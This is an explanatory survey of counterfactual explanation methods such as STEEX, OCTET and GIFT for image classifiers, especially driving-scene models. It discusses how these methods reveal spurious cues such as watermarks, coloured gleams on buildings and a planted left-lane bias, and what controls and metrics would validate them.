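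Earlier methods of this kind limited the ordinary Euclidean distance from the original image. Their edits spread across the whole picture and altered backgrounds that had nothing to do with the object. Boreiko and colleagues wanted to avoid these background changes, so they considered a more general distance:

‖d‖_p = (Σ |d_i|^p)^(1/p)

Here d_i is the change to pixel value i, and p = 2 gives the Euclidean distance. Their method repeatedly computes the change that would most increase the target probability within a fixed distance, assuming that the classifier responds linearly. That change is proportional to the gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1), unless a pixel reaches its darkest or brightest value.

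The change is proportional to the gradient when p = 2, and to the square of the gradient when p = 1.5, the value they chose. A background pixel whose gradient is a tenth of an object pixel's therefore receives a tenth of the object pixel's change when p = 2, but only a hundredth when p = 1.5. With p = 1, the edits were so concentrated that single pixels took on unnatural colours.

Boreiko and colleagues asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge edits of 94 images. The participants called the edits realistic in 38.2% of cases for p = 1.5, 33.8% for p = 2 and 23.5% for p = 1. They called the edits meaningful in 63.1% of cases for p = 1.5 and 64.0% for p = 2.

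Suppressing background changes makes sense if the classifier ignores the background. If the classifier responds weakly to the whole sky, squaring the gradients makes that dependence harder to see, much as a mask would. Compact background cues can still appear. For example, when the target class was the Granny Smith apple, the edits kept adding marks that looked like text.

Boreiko and colleagues then looked at the training images and found watermarks in 90 of the 1,300 pictures of Granny Smiths, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto. They added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs and measured precision, the share of images classified as Granny Smith that really show one. They also repeated the test on two other classifiers:

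| Classifier | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet B7 | 90.3% | 68.3% |

This is much stronger evidence than the original edits. The search only suggested that text might matter, while real training images and a watermark confirmed it. The watermark was the same for every classifier tested, so it could not contain a perturbation tailored to any of them.

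The pixel-editing method is hard to apply to the driving classifier, a DenseNet121, because the classifier would first need training against adversarial examples. That would produce a different network, which might not share the original's faults. Robustness can also reduce accuracy. The robust ResNet50 classified 57.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary one. The watermark test has neither drawback, and a tester could run a similar test with gleams on the existing DenseNet121.

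### Façades that no camera would record

A classifier may also fail on an edited façade because the façade is unlike anything in its training data. Jacob and colleagues observe that without the distance penalty, *STEEX* produces images too unnatural to be very interesting as explanations, although their exaggerated features still give some insight into the classifier. The penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

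One remedy is to reject unrealistic edits before looking at their effect. Tang and Law (2026) did this in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* for a model that scores how safe a street feels. An image editor made one change at a time, such as removing graffiti. A vision-language model then checked whether the picture still showed the same place, the change stayed local, and the result was realistic and plausible. The editor had up to five attempts at each change.

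Of 250 proposed changes, 177 passed. Repairs to street lighting were the most difficult, with a pass rate of 30%. This is discouraging for anyone studying gleams, which are also changes in lighting. According to the paper's poster, editing can accidentally alter the lighting or layout. Tang and Law conclude that "a score-changing edit is not automatically evidence".

Because the check comes before the scoring, an edit that fails it is rejected no matter how much it changes the classifier's output. However, the checker is also a trained model, and Tang and Law leave its calibration against human raters to future work.

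Realism alone is also a poor standard. Bender and colleagues value a crude image that clearly shows what a classifier uses over a polished one that doesn't. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites earlier work that likewise puts faithfulness to the classifier ahead of plausibility. If adding a crude red patch to a wall changes the classifier's output to Stop, the classifier is using red patches on walls as evidence for Stop. How much this matters on the road depends on how often real walls look like that.

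### Three readings of the gleams

The classifier may have learned to associate red façades with Stop because coloured light on buildings, such as reflected signals, correlated with the label in the training images.

The classifier may be detecting colour, and so mistake a coloured gleam on a building for a traffic light. It could learn the colours from real traffic lights alone, even if buildings had no link to the labels in the training images.

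The gleam may be an artefact of the search. It may have had little effect, and a reconstruction error, a hidden perturbation or the general oddness of the edited façade may have changed the classifier's answer instead.

Of the three explanations, an artefact is the least likely to be sufficient on its own. Reconstruction errors would not be expected to produce red when the target is Stop and green when it is Move Forward. ACE also produced gleams, even though it keeps the original pixels outside its edits. Hidden perturbations are harder to rule out, since *STEEX* and ACE both follow the classifier's gradients and could have combined a gleam with a faint pattern. Such patterns may have contributed to the flip in some scenes even if the classifier does respond to the colours.

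Telling a learned correlation from a colour detector is harder. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe a general tendency of neural networks to prefer simple cues, including colour casts and background textures, when several cues predict the label. This tendency could produce either fault. A colour detector seems somewhat more plausible because traffic lights are common in the training scenes and strongly tied to the labels, while façades that clearly reflect a signal are probably much rarer.

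### Controls that would separate them

The three readings predict different results for several tests:

| Test | Learned correlation | Colour detector | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the reconstruction | Original answer | Original answer | May already have flipped |
| Paste the edited façade into the photograph | Flips | Flips | May not flip |
| Paint the gleam by hand on a façade | Flips | Flips | Little effect |
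| Paint the gleam on a tree instead | Weaker effect | Similar effect | Little effect |
| Repeat with other seeds and generators | Gleams recur | Gleams recur | Edits vary |
| Find real façades with coloured light | More errors | More errors | No clear difference |

**Pasting the edited region.** A tester can combine the two images with a mask m that equals 1 on the façade and 0 elsewhere:

pasted image = m · x + (1 − m) · q

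Here x is the counterfactual and q is the query image. Everything outside the façade now comes from q. The pasted façade still contains reconstruction errors, so the tester should also paste in the same façade from the reconstruction. If only the version with the gleam flips the classifier's answer, the search's edit to the façade was enough to flip it. The façade could still contain a hidden pattern, so the tester also needs the hand-painted gleam.

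ACE and MaskDiME include a similar control because they keep the original pixels outside their masks. Jacob and colleagues do not report pasting *STEEX*'s façades back into the photographs. A tester could also copy a façade with a gleam from another real photograph. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes earlier work that similarly copied regions from one image into another. Copying avoids the generator, although visible seams might influence the classifier.

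The variety test by Guo and colleagues, which uses five runs per portrait, could be adapted to compare results across seeds. For the gleams, the test would count how many of the five runs colour the same façade. In the published pseudo-code for *STEEX*, every search starts from the same codes, so changing the seed would probably make little difference. Adding a small random shift to the starting codes would be a better test.

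Using other generators is the only one of these controls that published work has come close to applying to the gleams. STEEX and ACE produced gleams with different kinds of generator, but nobody planned this as a replication, and the published examples don't show how often the two methods would agree on the same scene. Zemni and colleagues examined the same network with another GAN and do not mention gleams, but they discuss too few scenes for that omission to be strong evidence.

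*GRAIL* (2026), which presents a method for explaining time-series models using any of three kinds of generator, warns that a more powerful generator can raise an explanation's measured faithfulness without making that measurement more meaningful. In its tests, the generator's estimates of its own uncertainty were unreliable on the same kinds of data where the explanations scored best. The generator therefore needs a separate test, such as how often the classifier gives the same answer for a reconstruction as for the original.

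A tester can give the same edited image to a second classifier trained on the same task, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark. Bender and colleagues measure the share of flips that also occur in a retrained second model, which they call the "non-adversarial rate".

An adversarial change made for one network can also fool another, so an edit that changes both classifiers' predictions may still contain a hidden perturbation. If the second classifier's prediction doesn't change, the edit may be an artefact, or only the first classifier may have the fault. A hand-painted gleam is easier to interpret because it wasn't optimised against either classifier. If it changes both predictions, the classifiers probably share the fault.

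The most informative control is to test the classifier on real images that contain the cue, because no search has altered them. Jeanneret and colleagues did something similar for a smile classifier when they photographed a person with high cheekbones. For the gleams, a tester could look through the BDD-OIA test images for façades with strong red or green light and no traffic light facing the car. If the classifier relies on this light, its errors should be Stop more often for red façades, and Move Forward more often for green ones, than in similar scenes without coloured light.

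Lit façades are more common at night, so the comparison scenes should have similar lighting and traffic. If the 4,572 test images include too few suitable photographs, the tester could paint gleams onto ordinary ones. The practical obstacles are small because Jacob and colleagues have released code for running *STEEX* and for training the segmentation network, which can locate the buildings.

### No answer key

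Even with a full set of controls, there would be no known correct explanation to compare with. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual methods, including MaskDiME, generally lack ground-truth annotations, which makes causal validation difficult. BDD-OIA records which actions are possible in a scene, but no dataset identifies the pixels that caused this particular DenseNet121's prediction.

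The controls can still show that a gleam changes the output, but not that it is the main reason for the classifier's answer to the original photograph, because other edits might have changed that answer just as easily. Researchers have a firmer standard when they train a known flaw into a classifier and check whether the edits expose it.

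## Can a hidden bias be recovered, by people or by software?

People can often recover a hidden bias from counterfactuals, and software has done so at least once. Zemni and colleagues deliberately trained a driving classifier with a fault and showed its counterfactuals to 20 people. Thirteen noticed the fault, compared with none of the 20 people in a control group who saw no counterfactuals. An automated method called GIFT later described the same fault in words. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the fault, but nobody knows the right answer for the coloured gleams on buildings.

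### The planted bias

The classifier predicts only whether the car can turn right. Zemni and colleagues trained it on BDD-OIA, a dataset of crowded driving scenes, so that a vehicle on the left could also make it answer "cannot turn right". A vehicle on the left usually doesn't affect a right turn. An oncoming car about to turn into the same side street can, but a classifier that treats every car on the left as an obstacle is clearly wrong.

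The classifier still responds to cars on the right, as it should, which makes the bias hard to notice. If we ignore everything except cars, the possible scenes are:

| Car on the left | Car on the right | Correct answer | Biased answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Can turn right | Can turn right |
| No | Yes | Cannot | Cannot |
| Yes | Yes | Cannot | Cannot |
| Yes | No | Can turn right | Cannot |

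The fault is visible only in the last row. BDD-OIA scenes contain more than five vehicles each, so many probably have cars on both sides, and in those scenes the biased answer is also correct.

The papers that introduced Progressive Exaggeration, DiVE and DiME had already used planted biases, but on portraits. Their classifiers learned from photographs in which two attributes, such as smiling and age, were correlated. A separate network, called an oracle, then checked whether the counterfactuals changed both attributes. Zemni and colleagues object that this test doesn't involve people. An oracle can show that the images contain evidence of the bias, but not that a person looking at them would notice it.

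### The user study

Zemni and colleagues split 40 people familiar with deep learning into two equal groups. Everyone first studied 16 driving images with the classifier's answers, and one group also saw an *OCTET* counterfactual for each image. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers for 12 new images, without counterfactuals. The images were balanced between ones the classifier got right and ones it got wrong.

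At the end, participants described in their own words what they had understood about the classifier. Nobody told them to look for a bias.

| | With counterfactuals | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Answers predicted correctly | 70% | 52.5% |
| Participants who used the word "left" | 13 | 0 |

If the counterfactuals had no effect, a gap in prediction scores this large or larger would occur about 3 times in 1,000 (p = 0.0028).

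Someone who ignores the classifier and judges only whether the car can turn right will agree with it when it is correct and disagree when it is wrong. Because the images are balanced, this strategy scores 50%. The control group scored 52.5%, which suggests that its members learned almost nothing about the classifier from 16 images and answers, even though they may have understood the scenes well.

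The same balance limits what the 70% means. Most classifiers are right far more than half the time, so on an ordinary sample of scenes the control group could have scored much higher just by knowing how to drive, and the counterfactuals would have added less to the score. The study measures how well people can anticipate a classifier's mistakes, a reasonable thing to measure when looking for a fault.

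### How far the study can be trusted

The groups are small, but the difference in bias detection is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the counterfactuals had made no difference, all 13 people who wrote "left" would have been in the same group only about once in 80,000 times. The size of the effect is much less certain, because 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

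The prediction scores are based on less data. With 12 images, the difference between 52.5% and 70% is about two more correct predictions per person (6.3 versus 8.4). The statistical test accounts for variation between people but not between images. If a few of the 12 scenes happened to have an isolated car on the left, another set of scenes could have given a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

Scoring the free-text answers by counting the word "left" is crude. It would wrongly credit a participant who wrote that the classifier looks at lane markings on the left, and miss one who wrote that cars anywhere in the picture prevent a right turn, which is close to the truth. Nobody in the control group used the word, which suggests that people rarely use it by accident, so false credit is probably the smaller problem.

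The choice of control group matters more. Its members had no explanation of any kind, so the study doesn't compare counterfactuals with other kinds of explanation. A saliency map might also have drawn attention to the cars on the left. The group with counterfactuals also saw 32 labelled examples instead of 16, which could explain some of the benefit. A fairer control group would have seen 16 additional photographs with the classifier's answers, or the same query images with random edits.

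The fault was also relatively easy to find because it involved cars, which are large and easy to name, and which *OCTET* can add, move and remove. A classifier that relies on road texture or window reflections would be a harder test for both the method and the participants. The 65% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how many people would notice a natural bias of that kind.

Seven of the 20 people missed the bias even with the counterfactuals to look at. Zemni and colleagues take this to confirm that automated benchmarks can be too optimistic, because people may not find the information that the images contain. A sample description of a driving counterfactual, in slides by Zablocki (2025), shows how easily a clue can be lost among its nine entries. A parked car has appeared on the far left and another on the far right, and the middle lane now has parked cars on both sides. The buildings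 are slightly closer, the street lights are easier to see, the sky is duller and the dashboard is brighter. A person would need to compare many pairs of original and counterfactual images to notice that cars keep appearing on the left.

### From pairs of images to general rules

Software can make those comparisons without getting tired. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, describe a procedure that turns a large set of counterfactuals into a short list of tested statements about a classifier. Zablocki and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The first version, from November 2024, divides the procedure into five stages:

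1. **Make counterfactuals.** For the driving classifier, GIFT uses *OCTET* to edit many query images until the answer flips.
2. **Describe the changes.** A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, receives each query image with its counterfactual and lists the differences.
3. **Propose rules.** A language model reads all the descriptions, together with the direction in which each answer changed, and suggests what the classifier responds to.
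4. **Test the rules.** GIFT checks whether each suggested feature goes together with the classifier's answers, then adds or removes the feature in real images to see whether the answers change.
5. **Combine the rules.** A user joins several features into one rule and tests the combination in the same way.

The second stage has to compare the two images directly. When Zablocki and colleagues had each image described separately, the language model no longer identified the planted bias. Separate descriptions of a busy street might each mention cars, buildings and a cloudy sky without revealing that one car appears in only one of the images.

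The language model in the third stage has no access to the images or the classifier, and the two answers appear in its instructions only as "class 0" and "class 1", so it can't use prior knowledge about right turns. The instructions include a warning that the descriptions are noisy and a request for factors that recur across many of them and that someone could check in an image.

Knowing the direction of each change helps to eliminate side effects. GIFT's descriptions compare the counterfactual with the original photograph, so they also include whatever *OCTET*'s reconstruction altered, such as, possibly, a brighter dashboard. If the dashboard becomes brighter both when the answer changes from "can" to "cannot" and when it changes from "cannot" to "can", the brightness is unlikely to be the cause. Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction instead would remove many of these side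 effects from the descriptions.

### Directed information

Editing images is slow, so GIFT first discards rules that have little connection with the classifier's answers. A question-answering model looks at each image in a validation set and decides whether the suggested feature, or concept, is present. GIFT then computes a score that Zablocki and colleagues call directed information:

DI(c, y) = I(c; y) / H(c)

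Here c records whether the concept is present and y is the classifier's answer. The entropy H(c) measures how uncertain we are about the concept before looking at an image:

H(c) = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

The mutual information I(c; y) measures how much knowing one of the two quantities reduces our uncertainty about the other:

I(c; y) = Σ p(c, y) · log [ p(c, y) / (p(c) · p(y)) ]

If the concept and the answer are unrelated, p(c, y) equals p(c) · p(y), so every logarithm is 0 and the score is 0. If the answer is always enough to tell whether the concept is present, the score is 1, or 100%.

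Suppose 50 of 100 images have a car on the left, and the classifier answers "cannot turn right" for 40 of those 50 and for 10 of the other 50. The association is strong, but the directed information is only 28%. In the experiments on portraits and driving scenes, GIFT tests a concept's causal effect only if its directed information is at least 15%. To reach that threshold with an even split, the classifier would have to answer "cannot" for about 72% of the images with the concept and 28% of those without it.

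Zablocki and colleagues say the score measures how much the concept explains the answer. But the formula divides by the uncertainty about the concept, so it measures how much knowing the answer reduces that uncertainty. Dividing by H(y) instead would give the quantity they describe. The two versions agree when the concept and the answer are equally uncertain, as in the example above, but can differ widely when the concept is rare.

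Rare cues score poorly in either version. If red gleams appeared on buildings in 2% of scenes and always made a classifier answer "Stop", and the classifier answered "Stop" in half of the other scenes, the directed information would be about 14%, just below the threshold. GIFT would drop the rule without testing it, even though the gleam would control the answer whenever it appeared. A developer looking for rare faults would do better to lower the threshold, although this would require more edits.

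### Causal Concept Effect

A rule that passes the first filter may still describe a coincidence. Cars on the left could go together with "cannot turn right" simply because streets with cars on the left also tend to have cars on the right. To separate the two possibilities, GIFT uses an image-editing model to add the concept where it is absent and remove it where it is present. The result is the Causal Concept Effect, or CaCE:

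CaCE(c) = (1/N) · Σ [ M(x with c) − M(x without c) ]

The sum runs over N images, each with an original and an edited version. M is the classifier's output, which is 1 for the class of interest and 0 for the other class.

Say that 100 images all show a car on the left, and that M is 1 for "cannot turn right". Removing the car has these invented results:

| Answer with the car | Answer without it | Images | Contribution of each |
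|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot | Can | 30 | +1 |
| Can | Cannot | 5 | −1 |
| No change | No change | 65 | 0 |

The effect is (30 − 5) / 100 = 0.25, even though 35 answers changed. The five changes in the unexpected direction might come from damage done by the editor, or from scenes where removing one car revealed another obstacle behind it.

A CaCE near zero doesn't prove that a concept is irrelevant, because opposite changes cancel. If the car changed 20 of 100 answers one way and 20 the other, the CaCE would be 0. Red and green gleams on buildings push the answer in opposite directions, so a rule about "coloured gleams" in general might appear to have no effect. Testing each colour separately would avoid the problem.

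In the first version of the paper, Zablocki and colleagues took the absolute value of the average, which also hid the direction of the effect. The February 2025 version keeps the sign and adds a second measure, the probability of a necessary and sufficient cause (PNS). For a given class, PNS counts only changes in the expected direction. In the example above, PNS is 0.30 for "cannot turn right" and 0.05 for "can turn right", and CaCE is the difference between the two. Readers can use both measures to work out how many answers changed in each direction.

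### Tests on simple scenes and faces

The February 2025 version first tests GIFT on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured balls, blocks and cylinders. Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers, covering six rules and two network designs. One rule was to answer 1 whenever the picture contained a yellow rubber object. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of the 12 classifiers. When it used separate descriptions instead of direct comparisons, it did so for only 4.

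The single failure shows why a user might want to combine rules. A classifier had learned to detect red metal objects, but the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", with CaCEs of 42.9% and 11.6%. When Zablocki and colleagues combined the two rules by hand, the CaCE rose to 61.6%.

In these tests, a rule that describes a classifier completely can still have a CaCE of only about 25%. A true rule should score 100%, since adding or removing the deciding object should always change the answer, but the 11 true rules scored between 24.2% and 71.7%. The shortfall must come from mistakes by the classifier, the question-answering model or the editor. "Metal object" scored lowest, perhaps because a picture often contains several metal objects and the editor has to remove them all. Comparing the scores of two different concepts can therefore be misleading, because one may be easier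 to edit.

On portraits, the classifier under examination distinguished old faces from young ones, and nobody had planted a bias in it. Several candidate rules had a strong association with the answer but very little effect on it:

| Candidate sign of "old" | CaCE | PNS | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 11.5% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.0% | 3.5% | 28.1% |
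| Drooping eyelids | 2.5% | 4.0% | 15.4% |
| Receding hairline | 2.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |
| Detailed background | not tested | not tested | 0.2% |

A receding hairline is the feature most closely associated with "old", yet adding or removing one hardly ever changed the classifier's answer. Glasses had by far the largest effect of any single feature. Zablocki and colleagues think this reflects a bias in the training data, where people labelled old wear glasses more often. Glasses only just passed the 15% filter, so a slightly stricter threshold would have excluded them from the causal test.

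Zablocki and colleagues infer from the low scores that the classifier is robust and doesn't depend heavily on any one attribute. The scores could instead be low because the editor changed hairlines and eyelids less convincingly than it added glasses, which are a separate object with a clear outline. The CLEVR results show that such editing failures can lower a score a great deal.

Combining features raised PNS here too, from 16% for glasses and 5% for a receding hairline to 25.4% for both. Glasses with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes reached 28.9%, the highest of the combinations. If a classifier adds up evidence, two features may push a face across the threshold when neither would alone. A driving classifier that lets a green light outweigh a stopped car would also need a test that changes both features together.

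### The driving classifier

For the driving test, Zablocki and colleagues used the biased Turn Right classifier from the *OCTET* study. Their February 2025 results contain three strong candidate reasons for "cannot turn right":

| Candidate reason | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 51% | 53% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 45% | 47% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 27% | 29% |

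The second is a slightly narrower version of the planted bias, which a single car on the left was supposed to trigger. Nobody had told the language model about the bias. The other two are reasonable grounds for not turning right.

PNS and CaCE differ by 2 percentage points in each row, so only about 2 images in 100 changed in the unexpected direction. If the editor's side effects had been flipping answers more or less at random, we would probably see more of these changes. The editor could still have inflated the score for the left lane by placing some of the new cars in the middle or on the right, where they would be relevant. Running the same edits on a classifier trained without the bias would show how much of the 45% the bias accounts for.

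The ranking is also hard to interpret because the three reasons overlap. Adding dense traffic to an empty street usually adds cars on the left too, so the planted bias may have contributed to the 51% for dense traffic in general. A more specific pair of tests would add cars on the left while keeping the right clear, and then do the reverse. The first edit should change a biased classifier's answer but not a sound one's.

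Someone still has to recognise that the second reason is a fault, because GIFT supplies three statements with similar scores and doesn't indicate which one makes sense as a driving rule. That judgement is easy for left-lane traffic and a right turn, but it would be harder for the brake lights of a car two lanes away, which are sometimes relevant.

Zablocki and colleagues compare GIFT with other ways of finding the same bias:

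| Source of the hypothesis | Bias found |
|---|---|
| A language model's own guesses, without counterfactuals | No |
| People shown only images and answers | No |
| GIFT with each image described separately | No |
| People shown counterfactuals | By 65% of them |
| GIFT | Yes |

The first row shows a limitation of methods that ask a language model to list a classifier's likely weaknesses and then test each one. GPT-4's list did not include cars on the left, so testing the listed weaknesses could not have found this fault. A current model might well include them, but a list written without any evidence from the classifier can only contain faults that seem plausible in advance.

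The last two rows don't show whether people or software do better, because one is a rate among 20 people and the other is a success on a single classifier. Repeating the procedure with different query images, or with ten different planted biases, would give a rate for GIFT as well. The test also wasn't blind. Éloi Zablocki and Matthieu Cord worked on both *OCTET* and GIFT, so the team knew the expected answer while choosing the models and thresholds. The result could still be correct, but the evidence would be stronger if an independent team planted the bias and kept it secret.

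### Errors from the models inside GIFT

GIFT relies on a chain of trained models, and each can introduce errors of its own.

**The captioning model can overlook a change.** The language model can only propose rules about what the captions describe. A new car is easy to describe, but the captions may omit a faint red gleam on a shop window or a slightly different road surface, or cover it with a vague remark such as "buildings look different". GIFT is therefore least likely to find the subtle background cues that only a close look at the counterfactuals would reveal. The captioner for portraits was Pixtral-12B, a 2024 model, and the driving experiment used a similar set-up. A stronger model could replace it without other changes to the procedure.

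The language model can invent a pattern or miss one. The causal test should catch invented patterns, because editing an irrelevant feature will rarely change the answers, but it can't catch missed ones, as with the classifier for red metal objects.

**The question-answering model can give wrong answers about what is in the picture, which affects both filters.** If it misses a car on the left, GIFT will add another one, the classifier's answer will probably stay the same, and the measured effect will be too low. Errors that depend on the scene are worse. For example, a model that often misses cars at night would make the concept look more like a daytime feature than it is.

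**The editing model can change too much or too little.** An incomplete removal hides a real effect, and an edit that also alters the lane markings can create a false one. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that editing an image is not as good as changing the physical scene before taking the photograph, and that their test assumes the rest of the picture stays roughly the same. The checks for editing artefacts in individual counterfactuals also apply to these edits.

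Unlike a counterfactual search, the editor follows a written instruction and doesn't use the driving classifier's gradients, so it can't add a hidden adversarial pattern to the edited car. When a rule from *OCTET*'s counterfactuals also holds for the edited images, two different generators have produced compatible evidence.

A high CaCE is good evidence that adding or removing a feature, as the editor draws it, changes the classifier's answers, but it doesn't reveal how the network computes them. A low CaCE may reflect a poor edit rather than a faulty rule. The abstract of the 2026 version therefore goes too far in saying that the test ensures the final explanations are faithful to the model's "true reasoning process".

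### Two simpler summaries

A developer can also summarise many counterfactuals without any language model. Jacob and colleagues did this with *STEEX* by measuring how far the search moved the code of each class and averaging the result over many images:

average change of class c = (1/N) · Σ ‖z_c − z₀,c‖

As before, z₀,c is the code for the query image and z_c is the code after the search. A large average suggests that the classifier depends on that class. Jacob and colleagues demonstrated the idea on portrait classifiers, not on driving scenes. Since the codes of different classes can have different scales, it is safest to compare the averages for the same class in two classifiers. If a search moves the code for skin much further for an "age" classifier than for a "smile" classifier, the difference can't be due to the scale of the skin code.

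Hinns and Martens (2024) proposed counterfactual frequency tables, which count changes instead of averaging their size. Their method divides an image into labeled segments and finds a small set of segments that must change for the classifier to change its answer. The table lists how often each label appears in these sets. If "watermark" appears in a large share of the explanations for pictures of horses, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut.

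The two summaries can give different results. Suppose the code for buildings changes by 0.1 in each of 100 driving scenes, while in another 100 it changes by 1.0 in ten scenes and not at all in the rest. The average change is 0.1 in both cases. The first pattern might just be slight retouching that accompanies every edit, whereas the second could mean that the classifier relies heavily on buildings in a tenth of scenes. A frequency table would distinguish them if it counted only changes above some minimum size. *STEEX* needs such a minimum because its squared distance favors small changes to many classes.

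Neither summary, in its basic form, would have exposed the planted left-side bias. Both would show that cars matter for a right turn, which is also true of a sound classifier. *STEEX* could not separate cars on the left from cars on the right, since all cars share one code. A frequency table could use "car on the left" and "car on the right" as separate labels, but only if somebody had thought to make that distinction. GIFT's main advantage over a table is that its written descriptions can mention position, colour or distance without anyone choosing the categories in advance.

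For gleams on buildings, the simpler methods may be better. "Building" is already a class in standard street-scene segmentation, and a table doesn't depend on a captioner detecting a faint patch of colour. If the count for buildings were high, a developer would know where to look, and could then test for a causal effect, which a table can't do, by adding or removing gleams in real photographs.

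## Does reliance on context make driving models fail, and can training remove it?

Driving models have performed worse because they relied on cues that accompany the right action but don't determine it. The clearest evidence comes from models that control a simulated car, not from the classifiers whose counterfactuals showed coloured gleams on buildings. Retraining on edited images can reduce this reliance, but the published tests use everyday photographs, faces and medical images rather than driving scenes, and some fixes lower accuracy.

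### How a classifier learns a spurious cue

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its errors on labelled images. This procedure does not distinguish a feature that determines the correct action from one that merely coincides with it.

Suppose that the lighting of the façades agrees with the correct answer in 95% of the training scenes but in only 50% of scenes in a new city, which is no better than guessing. Suppose also that traffic lights, vehicles and lane markings are easy to read in 80% of scenes. A classifier that uses only this road evidence is right 98% of the time in the easy scenes and 58% of the time in the others, or 90% overall. These invented numbers give three possible classifiers:

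| What the classifier uses | Accuracy in the training city | Accuracy in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| Road evidence only | 90% | 90% |
| Façades only | 95% | 50% |
| Road evidence where it is easy to read, façades elsewhere | 97.4% | 88.4% |

The last row assumes the façades are equally reliable in easy and hard scenes, so its accuracy in the training city is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 95%. Training favours this mixture because it makes the fewest errors. It also does best on an ordinary test set, because test images usually come from the same places as the training images.

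A few exceptions in the training data may not stop a network from relying on a spurious cue. Delzer and Bender trained a network to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, using 800 images in which the background's brightness also indicated the correct answer 98% of the time. The network's accuracy was 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation, but 51.1% on test images where the background carried no information.

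It had nevertheless classified every training image correctly, including the 16 with a misleading background. It had apparently memorised those 16, since its accuracy on new images with misleading backgrounds was as low as 1.8% for one of the two classes.

### Causal confusion in models that drive

In imitation learning, a model learns to drive by copying recorded human actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If someone covers the dashboard, the model has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead.

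More information can therefore make a model worse. As evidence, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving models with the same architecture in the video game GTA V. Only one of them received the car's past path:

| Measure | With the past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on unseen recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.9 | 269.0 |
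| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with the extra information predicted human actions better but did worse on every driving measure. The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the size of the difference is uncertain.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the input of game-playing models. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions of the expert's moves but lowered the score when the model played. To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the best subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions.

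A driving model's actions affect its later inputs, so one mistake can lead to another. A classifier that labels separate photographs has no such feedback, so the losses in simulation may overstate how much reliance on context harms its accuracy. The same feedback would occur if a car acted on the classifier's outputs.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two forms of the problem. In the inertia problem, a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a model repeats its previous action. Motion blur, a suspected cue in single photographs, could cause a weak form of the inertia problem because it shows whether the car carrying the camera is moving.

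The same paper cites earlier work that blames the failures not on causal confusion but on covariate shift, in which the model's own actions lead it into situations unlike its training data. Asking an expert what to do in those situations addresses both problems but takes a lot of work. The easier fixes each target one form of causal confusion, and according to the paper, nobody has shown that any of them works for another form.

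More recent driving models have a similar shortcut, the car's own speed and other motion data, known as ego status. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that removing camera perception hardly changes the usual scores on the nuScenes dataset. Those scores are open-loop, meaning they compare a planned path with a recorded one and the model never controls the car.

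Benchmark designers have tried to make this shortcut less useful. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that the NAVSIM benchmark uses a baseline that keeps the car's velocity constant to filter out nearly trivial scenes, and scores a short simulated drive instead of the distance from the recorded path. Its designers concluded that ego status alone was still useful but could no longer compete with sensor data.

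Other researchers have tried changing the model or its training. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) processes the scene and the car's motion separately and reports less reliance on the shortcut. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the problem to inconsistent human demonstrations and uses the model's perception of the scene as the main training signal. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge.

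### Background importance is a poor diagnosis

If a heat map highlights the background, a developer might conclude that the classifier relies on a spurious cue. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested that inference on traffic-sign recognition. They rendered six synthetic datasets, each with 82 kinds of German sign, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images.

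In three datasets, every sign appeared in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a sign about children in a town. The other three had random backgrounds. Each group contained one dataset with only frontal views, one with moderate variation in camera angle and one with high variation.

Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset and measured the share of positive importance that fell on the sign itself. They used two heat-map methods: Kernel SHAP, which hides patches of the image and estimates how much each contributes, and GradCAM, which uses gradients inside the network. These are the results for networks trained on frontal views:

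| Network | Method | Random backgrounds | Likely surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Kernel SHAP | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | GradCAM | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Kernel SHAP | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | GradCAM | 81.5% | 68.7% |
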